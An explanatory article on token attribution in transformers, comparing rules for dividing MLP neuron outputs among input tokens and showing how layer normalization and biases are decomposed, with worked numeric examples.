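# How token contributions are carried through the MLP blocks of a transformer

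## Why do MLP blocks make it hard to say which input token contributed what?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and the model computes its prediction from the vectors that leave the top layer. By that point, each vector may depend on every token in the text. Token attribution is the task of working out how much each input token contributed to such a vector or to the prediction. For example, a developer might use it to check whether a classifier rated a film review as negative because of the word "tedious" or because of the director's name.

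One family of attribution methods writes each vector as a sum with one part per input token and follows the parts through the network's arithmetic. Most operations in a transformer layer allow this. The exception is the nonlinear function inside the multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which many papers call the feed-forward network. The best-known methods from 2020 to 2022 avoided this problem by leaving the MLP block out.

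### The transformer layer

Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block moves information between positions. For every position it computes a set of attention weights, one per token, which are positive and sum to one, and it adds up transformed copies of the tokens' vectors in those proportions. The MLP block handles each position separately, with the same parameters everywhere. On a vector h it computes

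MLP(h) = W₂ · g(W₁ · h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns h into a longer list of numbers, one for each neuron, and adding the bias b₁ gives the neurons' pre-activations. The activation function g then acts on each pre-activation separately. W₂ turns the results into a list of the original length, and b₂ shifts it. The simplest common choice of g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The language models BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU.

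Two further operations surround each block. A residual connection adds the block's input to its output. Layer normalization (LN) subtracts from a vector the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. BERT and GPT-2 place the normalization differently:

| Model | Vector after the attention block | Vector after the MLP block |
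|---|---|---|
| BERT | z = LN(x + Attention(x)) | y = LN(z + MLP(z)) |
| GPT-2 | z = x + Attention(LN(x)) | y = z + MLP(LN(z)) |

BERT uses the "post-norm" order of the original 2017 transformer. GPT-2, introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), moved the normalization to the input of each block and added one more after the last layer. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that this "pre-norm" order makes gradients behave well at the start of training, so the model doesn't need a slow warm-up phase. Pre-norm is now the standard, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), though some recent models normalize both the input and the output of each block, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists as Peri-LN.

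The placement of normalization matters for attribution. In a pre-norm model, the vector at each position is a running total that every block adds to, and nothing rescales that total until the final normalization. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In a post-norm model, each layer rescales the whole total twice.

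### A vector as a sum of token contributions

Let x(i) be the vector at position i at some point in the network, and let c(i,k) be the part of it that a method assigns to input token k. With n tokens,

x(i) = c(i,1) + c(i,2) + … + c(i,n)

The part c(i,k) is a token contribution. At the input to the first layer, the split is trivial because the vector at position k comes from token k alone. The remaining task is to compute the contributions after each operation from those before it.

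Attention output is easy to split by input token if the attention weights are treated as constants. An attention layer runs several copies of the mechanism, called heads, in parallel. For one head, let α(i,j) be the weight from position i to position j, and let V be the matrix that transforms the vectors it moves. Leaving out the bias, the head's output at position i is the sum over j of α(i,j) · V · x(j). If we replace each x(j) with its sum of contributions c(j,k) and group the terms by token, token k contributes the sum over j of α(i,j) · V · c(j,k). This split is exact because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding the results. The contributions from different heads add together, and the residual connection adds the old c(i,k) to the new one. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) applies this substitution layer after layer.

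This two-token example uses the identity matrix for V and omits layer normalization. Token A has the vector (4, 0) and token B has (0, 1.6). At B's position, the attention weights are 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, so attention delivers (3, 0) from A and (0, 0.4) from B. The residual connection then adds B's own vector, (0, 1.6). The result is (3, 2), to which A contributed (3, 0) and B contributed (0, 2).

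This kind of split treats attention weights as constants, but they depend on the tokens. It therefore misses any effect a token has on the output by changing where a head attends. A frozen quantity is a value that depends on the input but that the method treats as fixed. Attention weights are frozen here, and so is the standard deviation in layer normalization.

### Where the sum breaks

W₁ and W₂ are matrices, so contributions pass through them as they pass through V. The activation function g between them is the obstacle, because when a neuron receives a from one token and b from another, g(a + b) generally does not equal g(a) + g(b).

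Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from token A and −2 from token B. Its pre-activation is 1, so its output is 1. Applying ReLU to each token separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3 instead of 1. This mismatch arises because the inputs have opposite signs; two positive inputs would give the same total either way. With GELU, the totals differ even when both inputs are positive. GELU returns about 0.84 for an input of 1 and about 1.95 for an input of 2, so two tokens that each supply 1 produce about 1.95 together but 1.68 when activated separately. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* that measuring the size of each separately activated part is not mathematically valid.

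### Why an MLP block matters although it handles one position at a time

An MLP block can change how much each input token contributes to a position's vector, even though it processes each position separately and cannot bring in information from other positions. Attention has already mixed information from several tokens into the vector before it enters the block. The block can then enlarge the part that came from one token and shrink the part that came from another.

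Take the vector (3, 2) from the example above, with the contributions A = (3, 0) and B = (0, 2). A is longer, 3 to 2. Let the MLP block have two ReLU neurons without biases, and let W₂ be the identity matrix. Neuron 1 multiplies the first coordinate by 0.2 and neuron 2 multiplies the second coordinate by 2. The pre-activations are 0.6 and 4, both positive, so ReLU doesn't change them. A now contributes 0.6 to the block's output and B contributes 4, so B is ahead. The residual connection adds the block's input back, which narrows B's lead to 6 to 3.6. A's share of the sum of the two lengths has fallen from 60% to 37.5%.

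Each neuron here receives input from only one token and the ReLU multiplies by one, so there is no question of how to split a neuron's output between tokens. The reweighting comes entirely from the matrices, so even a linear MLP block could change which token ranks first. The nonlinearity also means that the reweighting can depend on the other tokens present. If neuron 2 also subtracted twice the first coordinate, A would supply −6 and B would supply 4, so the pre-activation would be −2 and the neuron would output zero. Without A, the same neuron would output 4, so A's presence removes B's contribution.

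### Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI

The methods that left out the MLP block first build a token map for each layer, a table of how much each input position contributes to each output position, and then combine the maps by matrix multiplication to cover the whole model. This is called rollout, and Abnar and Zuidema introduced it for raw attention weights in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Their method averages the weights over the heads in each layer, then averages the resulting table with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection. In the two-token example, the row for B's position changes from 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B to 0.375 for A and 0.625 for B.

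Multiplying the maps of successive layers adds up all the paths by which a token can reach a position. If A's position attends only to itself and another layer has the same map, token A can reach B's position in two ways. It can move there in the upper layer (1 × 0.375), or move there in the lower layer and stay (0.375 × 0.625). The total is about 0.61.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" symbol and recorded how much the prediction changed. At the top layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger pre-trained sentiment model, the correlations with input gradients were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They warned that the approach makes "many simplifying assumptions". Rollout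 is still in use. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to regression models but states that the result describes propagation through attention, not the exact evolution of the model's internal vectors.

Two methods kept the multiplication but replaced the raw attention weights with better single-layer scores. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) starts from contribution vectors like those in the example, carries them through both residual connections and both layer normalizations, and uses each vector's Euclidean length as its score. ALTI, introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022), covers only the attention block, with its residual connection and normalization. It scores a contribution by how close it lies to the full output vector. It sums the absolute differences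 between the two, subtracts this distance from the output's own length (the sum of its absolute entries), sets negative results to zero, and rescales the scores to sum to one. Ferrando and colleagues preferred distance because it reflects a vector's direction as well as its size, and absolute differences because a few outsized coordinates can dominate a Euclidean length.

Ignoring normalization, GlobEnc and ALTI agree on the example. GlobEnc's lengths are 3 for A and 2 for B. In ALTI, the output (3, 2) has length 5, and A is at distance 2 from it and B at distance 3. Subtracting these distances from 5 gives scores of 3 and 2, or 60% and 40%. Both methods rank A first, but B ranks first after the MLP block and its residual connection.

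Modarressi and colleagues explained in *GlobEnc* that they omitted the MLP block because they could not derive a linear split for its nonlinear activation function. They added that the block still has some influence on their scores, since its output affects the standard deviation by which the second normalization divides. But the division uses the same number for every token's contribution at a given position, so within one layer it cannot move one token ahead of another, which the MLP block does in the example.

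There was reason to doubt that an analysis could safely leave out a component as large as the MLP block. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, it holds about two thirds of a layer's parameters in typical models such as BERT and the GPT series. In the smallest GPT-2, for example, a vector has 768 entries and the MLP block has four times as many neurons. Attention therefore needs four 768 × 768 matrices, with about 2.4 million parameters, while W₁ and W₂ together hold about 4.7 million. But a parameter count shows only what the block could do, and a large block might still treat the contributions of all tokens at a position much alike.

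Elhage and colleagues also removed the MLP blocks, although they used exact sums over paths through small models rather than rollout. They reported "much less success" in understanding MLP blocks and called this a major weakness of their work. In *DecompX*, Modarressi and colleagues criticize a second limitation of *GlobEnc* and ALTI. Rollout reduces each contribution vector to a single number before the next layer, and that layer's matrices cannot act on that number as they would on the vector.

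### Completeness

Any method that includes the MLP block has to divide g(a + b) between the tokens. The usual minimum requirement is completeness, which means that the token contributions, plus any separate bias term, add up exactly to the quantity explained. To meet it, a method can keep the network's biases as a separate term, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, or spread them over the tokens, as *DecompX* does by default, but it cannot drop them.

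Dropping the MLP block also fails. In the example, the contributions (3, 0) and (0, 2) add up to (3, 2), but the layer's output before normalization is (3.6, 6), and most of B's effect is in the difference. Applying the activation function to each token's contribution separately fails too. For the neuron with inputs 3 and −2, the separate results add up to 3, but the actual output is 1.

However, many splits satisfy completeness. The same neuron's output of 1 can be split into 3 for A and −2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for B, or 0.5 for each. B opposes the output in the first split, contributes nothing in the second, and contributes as much as A in the third.

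## How can a neuron's output be divided among the tokens that fed it?

Researchers have proposed at least five rules for dividing a neuron's output among tokens. All of them satisfy completeness, but they don't all give the same answer. For the ReLU neuron that receives 3 from token A and −2 from token B, three of the rules give A a contribution of 3 and B a contribution of −2. Shapley values, which come from game theory, give 2 and −1. DePass, an attribution method from 2025, gives about 0.99 and 0.01.

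At a given position, token j's share sⱼ of a neuron's pre-activation is the product of the neuron's row of W₁ with token j's contribution to the block's input. The shares, with the bias b₁ counted as one more, add up to the pre-activation S, and the neuron outputs g(S). A rule for dividing g(S) turns each share sⱼ into a contribution rⱼ. Multiplying rⱼ by the neuron's column of W₂ and adding over all neurons gives token j's contribution to the block's output.

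A GELU neuron with three tokens shows the differences between the rules more clearly than the ReLU neuron does. Let A supply 2, B supply −1.5 and C supply 0.5. Then S is 1 and the output is GELU(1) = 0.841.

| Rule | Contribution rⱼ | A (2) | B (−1.5) | C (0.5) | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule | sⱼ · g(S)/S | 1.68 | −1.26 | 0.42 | none |
| Integrated gradients from zero | sⱼ · ∫₀¹ g′(tS) dt | 1.68 | −1.26 | 0.42 | none |
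| Tangent at S | sⱼ · g′(S) | 2.17 | −1.62 | 0.54 | −0.24 |
| Shapley value | average change in output when token j joins | 1.42 | −0.93 | 0.36 | none |
| Softmax share | g(S) · exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.15 | none |

Each row sums to 0.84, apart from rounding. A ranks first in every row. B, which pushes the pre-activation down, has a large negative contribution under four of the rules and a small positive one under the softmax share.

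### The ratio rule

In *DecompX*, Modarressi and colleagues replace the activation function with a straight line through the origin and the point (S, g(S)). Each token's share is multiplied by the line's slope, g(S)/S, which is the neuron's output divided by its input. In the example the slope is 0.841. The contributions add up to the true output because the line meets the activation function at S.

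The rule assumes that g(0) = 0 and that g is monotonic, meaning that it never falls as its input rises. Without the first assumption, the ratio can become very large when the pre-activation is near zero. The sigmoid returns 0.5 at zero, for example, so a sigmoid neuron with a pre-activation of 0.01 has a ratio of about 50. Two tokens that supply 1 and −0.99 would then get contributions of about 50.25 and −49.75, although the output is only 0.5025.

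If g never decreases and passes through the origin, g(S) cannot have the opposite sign to S. The ratio g(S)/S is then never negative, so a token that raises the pre-activation never gets a negative contribution to the neuron's output. GELU breaks the assumption that g never decreases. As its input drops from 0 to about −0.75, its output falls to −0.17, then rises back towards zero as the input drops further. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and ignore it because the values are small. A stronger defence is that GELU's output always has the same sign as its input, so the ratio is positive everywhere, which is all the rule needs.

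Modarressi and colleagues also mention that each token could have its own slope, which might follow the curve more closely. They decided against this because it would need more justification and they prioritized completeness and efficiency.

### Integrated gradients give the same split

Kobayashi and colleagues instead used integrated gradients, a general attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. The method follows a straight line from a baseline input, which usually represents the absence of information, to the actual input. At every point on the line, it takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input. An input's contribution is its total change along the line multiplied by the average of the derivatives with respect to that input.

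Kobayashi and colleagues apply this only to the activation function, because the rest of the layer already splits exactly. They treat the neuron as a function of n separate numbers, G(s₁, …, sₙ) = g(s₁ + … + sₙ), and set the baseline to zero for every share. Since g(0) = 0, the output at the baseline is zero, so none of the neuron's output is left unassigned.

The integral has a simple closed form. At a fraction t of the way along the line, the shares are ts₁, …, tsₙ and their sum is tS. G depends on the shares only through their sum, so its derivative with respect to any one of them is g′(tS). Token j's contribution is therefore

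rⱼ = sⱼ · ∫₀¹ g′(tS) dt

Substituting u = tS turns the integral into (1/S) · ∫₀ˢ g′(u) du, which equals (g(S) − g(0))/S. With g(0) = 0, this leaves

rⱼ = sⱼ · g(S)/S

This is the ratio rule. The ratio is the average slope of the activation function between 0 and S. For the example neuron, GELU's slope is 0.5 at an input of 0, 0.87 at 0.5 and 1.08 at 1, and its average from 0 to 1 is 0.841.

The identity fails in two cases. If g(0) is not zero, integrated gradients leave g(0) as a constant and stay finite, while the ratio rule diverges as S approaches zero, as in the sigmoid example. If the shares cancel exactly, so that S = 0, the ratio is 0/0, but the integral gives g′(0), which is 0.5 for GELU. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so a value has to be chosen by convention.

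For the activation function, the derivation above shows that the DecompX rule and the split used by Kobayashi and colleagues return the same numbers when given the same shares. Both are exact in that their contributions add up to g(S), and both use a straight line that does not match g at other values of the pre-activation. Kobayashi and colleagues nevertheless call the DecompX rule a "coarse linear approximation" and describe their own split as one without approximation. They leave the effect of the approximation on their analysis to future work. The methods differ in their treatment of the bias and in scope, since Kobayashi and colleagues analyse one layer at a time.

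The general fact behind the identity was already in the attribution literature. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list a property called proportionality, which requires contributions to be proportional to the inputs when a function depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that integrated gradients is the only attribution method that satisfies proportionality, completeness and three further conditions.

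The ratio rule follows from proportionality without any integral. If rⱼ = k · sⱼ for every token, the contributions add up to k · S, and completeness requires this to equal g(S). So k = g(S)/S whenever S is not zero. A neuron receives only the total, so a unit of pre-activation from A has the same effect as a unit from C. This is some reason to assume proportionality, which gives every unit the same credit, k. In the example, k is 0.841.

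The closed form also reduces computation. Kobayashi and colleagues evaluate the integral numerically and warn that their analysis would require a lot of computation on models with billions of parameters. The closed form needs only one division per neuron, but the method still has to carry a separate vector for every pair of input and output positions.

The identity holds for one neuron at a time, but not for integrated gradients on a whole model. In the whole-model case, the integration path is a straight line from baseline embeddings to the actual ones, and attention weights, normalization divisors and pre-activations all change along it. Modarressi and colleagues compare their method with whole-model integrated gradients in their experiments, and the two give different scores.

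### The ratio is a gate

GELU is defined as u · Φ(u), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u, so the ratio of its output to its input is Φ(u). SiLU, or Swish, is u · sigmoid(u), so its ratio is sigmoid(u). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), a paper on recovering the weights of MLP blocks, gives these definitions of GELU and SiLU. ReLU's ratio is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

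| Pre-activation S | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU ratio | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU ratio, Φ(S) | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| SiLU ratio, sigmoid(S) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| GELU slope at S | −0.09 | −0.08 | 1.08 | 1.01 |

All three functions therefore multiply their input by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The ratio rule computes the gate from the full pre-activation, then holds it constant, like the attention weights, while it splits the input among the tokens. Because the gate never exceeds 1, a token's contribution is never larger in size than the share of the input it supplied. A contribution can still exceed the neuron's output, as A's 1.68 does, because other tokens cancel the excess.

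Freezing the gate leaves out a token's effect on the gate. If B were absent from the example, the pre-activation would be 2.5, the gate would be 0.994 and the output would be 2.48. B therefore lowers the output by 1.64, but the ratio rule gives it −1.26. The missing 0.38 comes from B lowering the gate, which reduces the contribution of A and C from 2.5 × 0.994 = 2.48 to 2.5 × 0.841 = 2.10. The ratio rule takes this amount out of the shares of A and C, because it multiplies their inputs by the smaller gate.

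*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same technique to complete language models. It freezes the gate inside Swish and similar functions at its current value, then computes the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input embeddings. Multiplying this matrix by the embeddings reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, does not reproduce the output. The frozen Jacobian is accurate only at that one input and fails for inputs very close to it, so an accurate sum is no evidence that the same multipliers would predict the output for a slightly different text.

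### The tangent at the operating point

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, use the line that touches the activation function at S. Its slope is g′(S), and in general it misses the origin. Token j's contribution is sⱼ · g′(S), and the line's intercept,

c = g(S) − g′(S) · S

goes into a separate term that also collects the network's biases. In the example, the slope is 1.083 and the intercept is −0.242. The three tokens together get 1.083, which is more than the neuron's output, and the intercept makes up the difference.

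For ReLU the intercept is zero, so the tangent rule matches the ratio rule. For GELU the intercept is −S² · φ(S), where φ is the standard normal density. It is zero when S is zero, approaches zero as S grows large in either direction, and is never lower than about −0.29. Each neuron's constant is therefore small, but it is never positive, and an MLP block has thousands of neurons, so the constants need not cancel before W₂ combines them.

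Oh and Schuler call the separate term "bias-like". A true bias is a fixed parameter of the network, but this intercept depends on S and therefore on every token in the text. So part of the tokens' effect on the output is not assigned to any token, whereas the ratio rule leaves no such remainder.

The tangent rule, however, describes small changes accurately. If A's share rises from 2 to 2.1, the neuron's output rises by 0.109. The tangent slope predicts 0.108 and the ratio predicts 0.084. The two rules can also assign contributions of opposite sign. At S = −1, GELU's output falls as its input rises, so the tangent slope is −0.08, while the ratio is 0.16. A token that supplies 2 to such a neuron gets −0.17 under the tangent rule and 0.32 under the ratio rule. The tangent rule uses the slope at S, which measures how the output would respond to slightly more of that token, while the ratio rule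 uses the average slope from zero to S to give the token its part of the total change in output.

Oh and Schuler write that their decomposition is exact if the activation function is differentiable almost everywhere, which covers ReLU and GELU. Ohio State University's *Clippers 2/7*, which announces a talk by Oh on the same work, instead requires a piecewise linear activation function, which covers ReLU but not GELU. The broader condition is enough for the terms, including the intercept, to add up to the neuron's output, because the intercept absorbs whatever the slopes leave over. Under the narrower condition, the line also matches the activation function over a stretch around S, not just at S.

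### Shapley values

The Shapley value is a way to divide a joint cost or gain among the players of a cooperative game. For a neuron, the players are the tokens. The value of a group of tokens is the neuron's output when only that group supplies its shares and every other share is zero. One then puts the tokens in a random order, adds them one at a time and records how much the output changes as each one joins. A token's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders. With s(T) for the sum of the shares in a group T, the formula given by Sundararajan and Najmi becomes

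rⱼ = Σ over groups T without j of [ |T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ g(s(T) + sⱼ) − g(s(T)) ]

Three tokens have six orders:

| Order | Pre-activation after each step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2, 0.5, 1 | 1.95 | −1.61 | 0.50 |
| A, C, B | 2, 2.5, 1 | 1.95 | −1.64 | 0.53 |
| B, A, C | −1.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| B, C, A | −1.5, −1, 1 | 1.00 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| C, A, B | 0.5, 2.5, 1 | 2.14 | −1.64 | 0.35 |
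| C, B, A | 0.5, −1, 1 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.35 |
| Average | | 1.42 | −0.93 | 0.36 |

B's effect depends heavily on when it is added. GELU is nearly flat for negative inputs, so B changes the output by only −0.10 if it comes first. If it comes last, it cancels much of what A and C have supplied and changes the output by −1.64. B's average effect over all orders is smaller in magnitude than the −1.26 that the ratio rule gives. The credit per unit of share now differs between tokens: 0.71 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.72 for C.

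Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe a common framework for the two approaches. Both move from the baseline to the actual input and add up the changes along the way. Integrated gradients use a single straight path, along which all tokens grow together and the example neuron's pre-activation rises steadily from 0 to 1. The Shapley value averages over n! paths, one for each order in which the tokens can be switched on one at a time. These paths take the pre-activation as low as −1.5 and as high as 2.5, values it never has when all three tokens are present. Shapley values can therefore reflect interactions that the straight path misses, such as one token switching off a ReLU neuron that another would have activated. But they also depend on how the neuron behaves on partial inputs that real text may never produce.

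Shapley values owe much of their standing to a uniqueness theorem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists its four conditions:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the total, which is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: players with interchangeable roles get equal amounts.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- Additivity: the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game.

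Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule meets all four. His theorem covers only rules that work solely from the output of each group of players, so it doesn't exclude the ratio rule, which also uses the size of each share. Sundararajan and Najmi object that there are many ways to define a model's output when some features are absent, each with its own Shapley values, and that the results can differ so much that the uniqueness claim loses its meaning. For a single neuron, setting absent shares to zero is a natural definition, but this differs from deleting a word from the text, which would also change the attention weights and every earlier layer.

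Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of token groups doubles with each added token. Kobayashi and colleagues timed the computation on BERT-tiny, a version of BERT with two layers and 512 neurons in each MLP block. A 15-token input gives 15,360 combinations of position and neuron across the two layers, each with 32,768 groups of tokens, so the exact computation needs about half a billion evaluations of the activation function. It took more than 15 minutes on this input, as did two approximations that sample about 2,000 groups. Integrated gradients took less than a second.

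Kobayashi and colleagues also checked whether the choice of method changes their findings. On ten inputs of at most 15 tokens from a dataset of film reviews, they used integrated gradients and the three Shapley computations to measure how much the MLP block, the residual connection and the normalization each alter a layer's token map. The methods gave similar results, and the researchers conclude that the choice is unlikely to affect their claims much.

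The evidence for that is thin, since it comes from a tiny model and only ten inputs. The comparison is also indirect. It measures how much a component reorders the entries of a token map, averaged over inputs, and two methods can agree on this average but disagree about individual tokens. The entries are also vector lengths, which drop the sign of each contribution. The result supports using the method that needs less computation for statistics about whole layers, but it is little evidence that the two methods would explain a particular prediction the same way.

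*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) points out that Shapley values do not obey the chain rule in general. Computing exact Shapley values for every neuron and multiplying them through the layers therefore does not generally produce the Shapley values of the whole network. The uniqueness theorem justifies only the latter as attributions for the model's output.

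### The softmax share in DePass

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) computes the neuron's output once, holds it fixed and, instead of fitting a line, divides it among the tokens with a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into attention weights. Token j receives the fraction exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) of the output. The fractions are positive and add up to one, so completeness holds for any activation function, with no condition on g(0).

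In the example the fractions are 80% for A, 2% for B and 18% for C. No token can receive more than the neuron's whole output or a contribution of the opposite sign, which avoids large cancelling terms. If two tokens supplied 10 and −9, the ratio rule would give them 8.41 and −7.57 of an output of 0.84, while the softmax would give almost all of it to the token that supplied 10. However, a token that lowered the neuron's input still receives a small share of its output. That token's contribution to the model's final score can still be negative, but only through the direction in which the neuron writes or through other parts of the network.

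The exponential has other consequences, which follow directly from the formula:

- The rule does not reduce to the obvious answer when the neuron is linear. With shares of 4 and 3, GELU is practically the identity function, and the ratio rule, the tangent rule and Shapley values all give 4.00 and 3.00. The softmax gives 5.12 and 1.88.
- A token that supplies nothing still gets something, because exp(0) is 1. Adding 100 tokens with a share of zero to the example would move about 92% of the neuron's output to them. The effect shrinks when the real shares are much larger than 1.
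- The split depends on how finely one divides the text. Two tokens with shares of 0.25 together get more than one token with a share of 0.5.

The last effect appears in an example from Hong and colleagues. In a prompt about which continent Catalonia belongs to, the model's tokenizer splits "Catalonia" into two pieces, which score 6.16 and 1.27, or 7.43 together. When they treat the whole word as one component, it scores 6.38. They present this as an advantage because the method can score words directly. Under the ratio rule, with everything else frozen, the word's score would equal the sum of its pieces' scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that economists have used conditions on merging and splitting participants to characterize the cost-sharing method from which integrated gradients derive.

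Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax has a "heuristic origin" and defend it with an experiment that compares it with two alternatives. The first, linear-norm, subtracts the smallest share from all the shares and divides by the new total. In the GELU example this would give 0.54 to A, nothing to B and 0.31 to C. The token with the smallest share always gets nothing, however large that share is. The second, linear-weighted, splits the activation value linearly among the components. It appears to be the ratio rule, though their description is brief.

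The test used Llama-2-7b-chat on short factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". For each rule, it ranked the input tokens by their contribution to the correct answer, then masked the top-ranked tokens and measured the percentage drop in the answer's probability. A second test kept only the top-ranked tokens and measured the same drop.

| Test | Tokens masked or kept | Softmax | Linear-norm | Linear-weighted |
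|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the top tokens (higher is better) | 10% | 80.8 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| | 20% | 87.1 | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| | 50% | 98.2 | 96.6 | 92.4 |
| Keep only the top tokens (lower is better) | 10% | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| | 50% | 81.6 | 87.7 | 92.3 |
| | 90% | 43.5 | 54.9 | 71.6 |

The softmax does best in every row, and in several rows by a wide margin. In the bottom row, the model keeps the 90% of tokens that the linear-weighted rule ranks highest and still loses 71.6% of the answer's probability, so the lowest-ranked 10% must include tokens the model needs. This may be because the linear rule gives some tokens large negative contributions, which put them at the bottom of the ranking even though removing them changes a great deal. If so, ranking tokens by the absolute value of their contributions might close part of the gap, but Hong and colleagues don't report such a ranking in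 this comparison.

This is the only direct test of different apportioning rules within an otherwise identical method, and the rule with the weakest theoretical support did best. The test covers one model, Llama-2, and one kind of prompt. Many of the prompts have fewer than ten tokens, so masking 10% of the tokens mostly tests whether a rule ranks the right token first. Llama-2 uses gated MLPs, in which a neuron's output is the product of two projections, and such a product can be split linearly in more than one way. The comparison includes neither the tangent rule nor Shapley values.

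## What happens to token contributions at layer normalization and bias terms?

Layer normalization carries token contributions through exactly if the method treats the standard deviation of the whole vector as a constant. Biases are harder to handle because they don't come from any token, and how a method treats them can determine whether a token appears to support or oppose an output.

### Splitting layer normalization

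In symbols, the layer normalization of a vector y is

LN(y) = γ ⊙ (y − m(y)) / s(y) + β

where m(y) and s(y) are the mean and standard deviation, γ and β are the learned scale and bias, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

Suppose y is the sum of the contributions y₁ to yₙ. The mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, so subtracting m(y) from y gives the same result as subtracting each contribution's own mean from it and adding up. Dividing by the number s(y) and multiplying by γ also distribute over a sum. Therefore

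LN(y) = Σₖ γ ⊙ (yₖ − m(yₖ)) / s(y) + β

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of each token's contribution from that contribution, then divides the result by s(y), the standard deviation of the whole vector y. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) derived this rule in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* and called it the "distributive law" of layer normalization. *GlobEnc*, *DecompX* and the decomposition by Oh and Schuler all use it. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) rewrites the same operation with one matrix that subtracts the mean and a diagonal matrix that applies the learned scale γ, so the only nonlinear step is the division by s(y).

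In this example, two tokens contribute to a vector with four entries. The whole vector has a standard deviation of 2, and γ is (1, 0.5, 2, 1).

| Step | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | (5, 0, 2, 1) | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (5, 1, 5, 1) |
| Subtract own mean | (3, −2, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 2, −1) | (2, −2, 2, −2) |
| Divide by 2 | (1.5, −1, 0, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0, 1, −0.5) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Multiply by γ | (1.5, −0.5, 0, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0, 2, −0.5) | (1, −0.5, 2, −1) |

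The last column matches what layer normalization does to the undivided vector, before it adds β. If we divided each contribution by its own standard deviation instead, the third row would add up to about (0.79, −1.07, 1.63, −1.35), which is wrong. Both contributions would also have a length of exactly 2, so the difference in size between A and B would disappear.

A is longer than B at the start (5.5 versus 3.2) but shorter at the end (1.7 versus 2.1). The order changes because γ doubles the third entry, where B is largest. In trained models, γ is also one reason normalization cancels part of the MLP block's effect.

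Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much normalization matters inside the attention block. At each position, they took the length of what the position receives from other tokens and divided it by the sum of that length and the length of what it keeps from its own vector. On 992 Wikipedia passages, this share averaged 22.3% in BERT-base when the analysis covered attention and the residual connection, and 18.8% when it also covered normalization. In RoBERTa-base, a retrained variant of BERT, the share fell from 19.6% to 16.2%. Normalization divides both lengths at a given position by the same number, so the fall must come from subtracting the means and from the learned scale γ.

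### The frozen divisor

The split is exact, but s(y) depends on every token that contributed to y. When a token makes the vector larger, it also shrinks every other token's contribution, and treating s(y) as a constant leaves out this effect.

Adding a third token C to the example, with the contribution (8, −8, 8, −8), changes the whole vector to (13, −7, 13, −7) and raises its standard deviation from 2 to 10. After the division, C's part is (0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8), and the parts of A and B are a fifth of their earlier size. C's part is four fifths of the sum, (1, −1, 1, −1), but removing C would leave the sum unchanged, because it was already (1, −1, 1, −1) before C was added.

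This happens because layer normalization discards the size of its input. If every contribution doubled, the output would stay the same, but the split with a frozen divisor would predict an output twice as large. The example is extreme because C's contribution points in exactly the same direction as the rest of the vector after the means are removed. A contribution that points in another direction would change the output as well as the divisor.

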